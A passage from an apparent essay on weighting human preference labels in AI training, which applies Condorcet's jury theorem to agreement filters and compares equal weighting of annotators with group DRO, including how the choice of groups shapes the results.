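The best argument for favouring pairs on which annotators agree comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting between two options, and it has three conditions:

- One option is correct.
- Each voter is more likely than not to choose it.
- Voters make their mistakes independently.

A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each of $n$ voters (an odd number) is right with probability $a$, the majority is right with probability

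$$\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}a^k(1-a)^{n-k}$$

| Annotators | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The theorem fits factual questions fairly well. If two responses give different boiling points for ethanol and most annotators independently look up the answer, the dissenting labels are probably errors and dropping them improves the data.

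Even on factual questions, a common misconception can mislead every annotator. If all annotators confidently make the same mistake on a tenth of pairs, a panel of any size can be right on at most 90% of them. AI judges probably meet the theorem's independence condition less well than people do, because they learn from overlapping text. The theorem also doesn't support using low loss to define "easy" pairs, because a low loss shows only that a label agrees with a model, which may have learned the same mistakes as the annotators.

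The theorem doesn't apply to questions of taste, because neither response is correct. When 80% of people prefer a short answer about necklaces, the vote measures how popular that answer is, and the other 20% aren't mistaken. If a developer defines "correct" as whatever most people prefer, the majority is right by definition, so its agreement can't be evidence of anything further.

Moral questions are harder to classify. Some may have correct answers, but annotators who grew up in the same culture may share the same moral blind spots, as people did during the centuries when nearly everyone wrongly thought slavery was acceptable. There is also no answer key for checking whether each annotator is right more than half the time.

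A single label can mix all of these. An annotator has to make one choice even when a response is accurate but rude. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that comparisons don't record why someone preferred a response, or whether they were expressing a personal preference or a view about the public good. An agreement filter is therefore easiest to justify for pairs that a developer has already identified as factual, such as arithmetic or translation.

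### Equal weight and persistent minorities

The case for weighting people equally starts from the idea that nobody's preferences matter more than anyone else's just because of who they are. Group DRO violates this. If it gives two groups of 90 and 10 people the same total weight, each person in the smaller group counts nine times as much as each person in the larger one. Someone could also gain influence without changing their mind if a developer moved them into a smaller group.

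(Treating people equally means weighting by annotator, not by pair.)

The usual reply is that when everyone's vote has equal weight, the same people can lose every time. Suppose a model answers 100 contested questions, and 20% of people disagree with the majority on each one. If the dissenters are different people each time, everyone gets their preferred answer on about 80 questions. If the dissenters are always the same people, they never get their preferred answer. Equal weight treats the two situations identically, although the second gives one group a much stronger complaint.

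Political systems protect persistent minorities in several ways, including proportional representation, constitutional rights and regional self-government. For a shared model, the main question is how often the minority should get its way. The table assumes that the same 20% of people always dissent, and shows how many of the 100 questions the model answers as each person prefers.

| How the model answers | Each majority member | Each minority member | Average person |
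| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always as the majority prefers | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| In proportion to the groups' sizes | 80 | 20 | 68 |
| Half as each group prefers | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The complaint about always losing supports a change from the first row, but it doesn't show that the minority should get half. A proportional share would also answer the complaint, and would leave the average person better off than an equal split. Maximin favours the equal split, which group DRO also produces here if the reference model is equally likely to write either answer. Where users can tell the model which kind of answer they want, nobody needs to lose, and the shares matter only for the default answer.

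### Cases that divide the arguments

Suppose 5% of annotators consistently prefer answers that demean a religious minority. Their loss is high because the model has learned to avoid such answers, so group DRO gives them more weight. Under equal weighting they would be outvoted, but equal weighting would offer no protection if 60% of annotators had the same preference. The people the answers insult may not be among the annotators, in which case the loss omits the harm to them. The Rawlsian argument handles this case better because it counts the social conditions for self-respect among the goods that everyone needs. In training, all three approaches first need a rule about which preferences may count. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite one proposal, "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adapt a model to their liking within certain community rules.

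Suppose that a minority believes antibiotics cure flu and prefers answers that say so. The evidence from agreement supports discounting their labels, while group DRO gives those labels more weight. Giving these people the answer they prefer would harm them. If priority for the worst-off means improving their lives, the model should give them the correct answer, even though this raises their group's loss.

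However, the minority isn't always mistaken. Patients with a rare disease may know more about it than other annotators do. One annotator who is right 95% of the time is more reliable than a majority vote of five people who are each right 60% of the time, because that vote is right only 68% of the time. A developer therefore needs to know whether dissenters have relevant knowledge, and can't learn this from the number of dissenters or the model's loss on their labels.

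Giving priority to the worst-off group can fail to protect the worst-off people when a group is divided within itself. The arguments of Rawls and Parfit ultimately concern people, but group DRO compares group averages. If half of group A have a well-being of 9 and the other half 1, while everyone in group B is at 4, group A's average is 5. A rule based on group averages then gives priority to group B, although the worst-off people are in group A. This concern is realistic, since Ali and colleagues found only modest agreement on toxicity within each demographic group they compared.

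People also belong to several groups at once. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.8 for religious women and secular men, and 0.2 for secular women and religious men, and all four groups are the same size. Women, men, religious people and secular people then all have an average loss of 0.5. Group DRO would not prioritize any group, whether groups are defined by gender or by religion, even though the model serves half the annotators badly. Defining groups by both characteristics would reveal the problem, but combining characteristics in real data soon leaves very few people in each group.

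If the categories overlap and a label counts once for every group its annotator belongs to, someone who reports five characteristics has more influence than someone who reports one. Weighting each person equally avoids this, but it wouldn't reveal the badly served half either.

### Who draws the groups

These problems give a lot of power to whoever chooses the categories. On the 80/20 pair, the developer can change the result of group DRO without changing a single label:

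| How the developer groups 100 annotators | Model's probability that A is preferred |
| --- | --- |
| All in one group | 0.80 |
| 20 who prefer A; 60 who prefer A with 20 who prefer B | 0.75 |
| 80 who prefer A; 20 who prefer B | 0.50 |

Under group DRO, a developer can change the result by changing how annotators are grouped, much as politicians can change who wins an election by gerrymandering. If 99 of 100 annotators prefer A and one prefers B, uniform weighting gives A a probability of 0.99. If the developer records that one annotator as a separate group, group DRO gives A a probability of 0.50. Small factions therefore have an incentive to seek recognition as separate groups.

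Rawls's theory offers limited help with demographic categories. In later work, Rawls identified the least advantaged by their income and wealth, and said they are never identifiable as members of a particular sex, race or nationality. Some of these groups may be overrepresented among the poorest in a particular society, but membership in them is not part of the definition. Who is worst off may also change from one arrangement to another.

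The choice of groups can also depend on what researchers happen to measure. Ali and colleagues compared groups by gender, politics and ethnicity in their training experiments. They left out age because it affected only ratings of helpfulness, and the experiments covered toxicity and emotional awareness. This was reasonable for their purpose, but a developer who reused the same three categories could not protect participants in their fifties, who found the responses less helpful than younger people did.

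A developer could instead define groups by the characteristics that discrimination law protects, by how annotators describe themselves, or by types inferred from their choices. Legal categories have some democratic authority, but lawmakers chose them for purposes such as employment and housing, and these categories may not match differences in what people want from a chatbot. Self-description leaves out people who don't want to disclose their religion or politics. Inferred types can follow real differences in preference, but the people assigned to them may not recognise themselves as a group, which makes it hard for anyone to speak for them or contest their classification.
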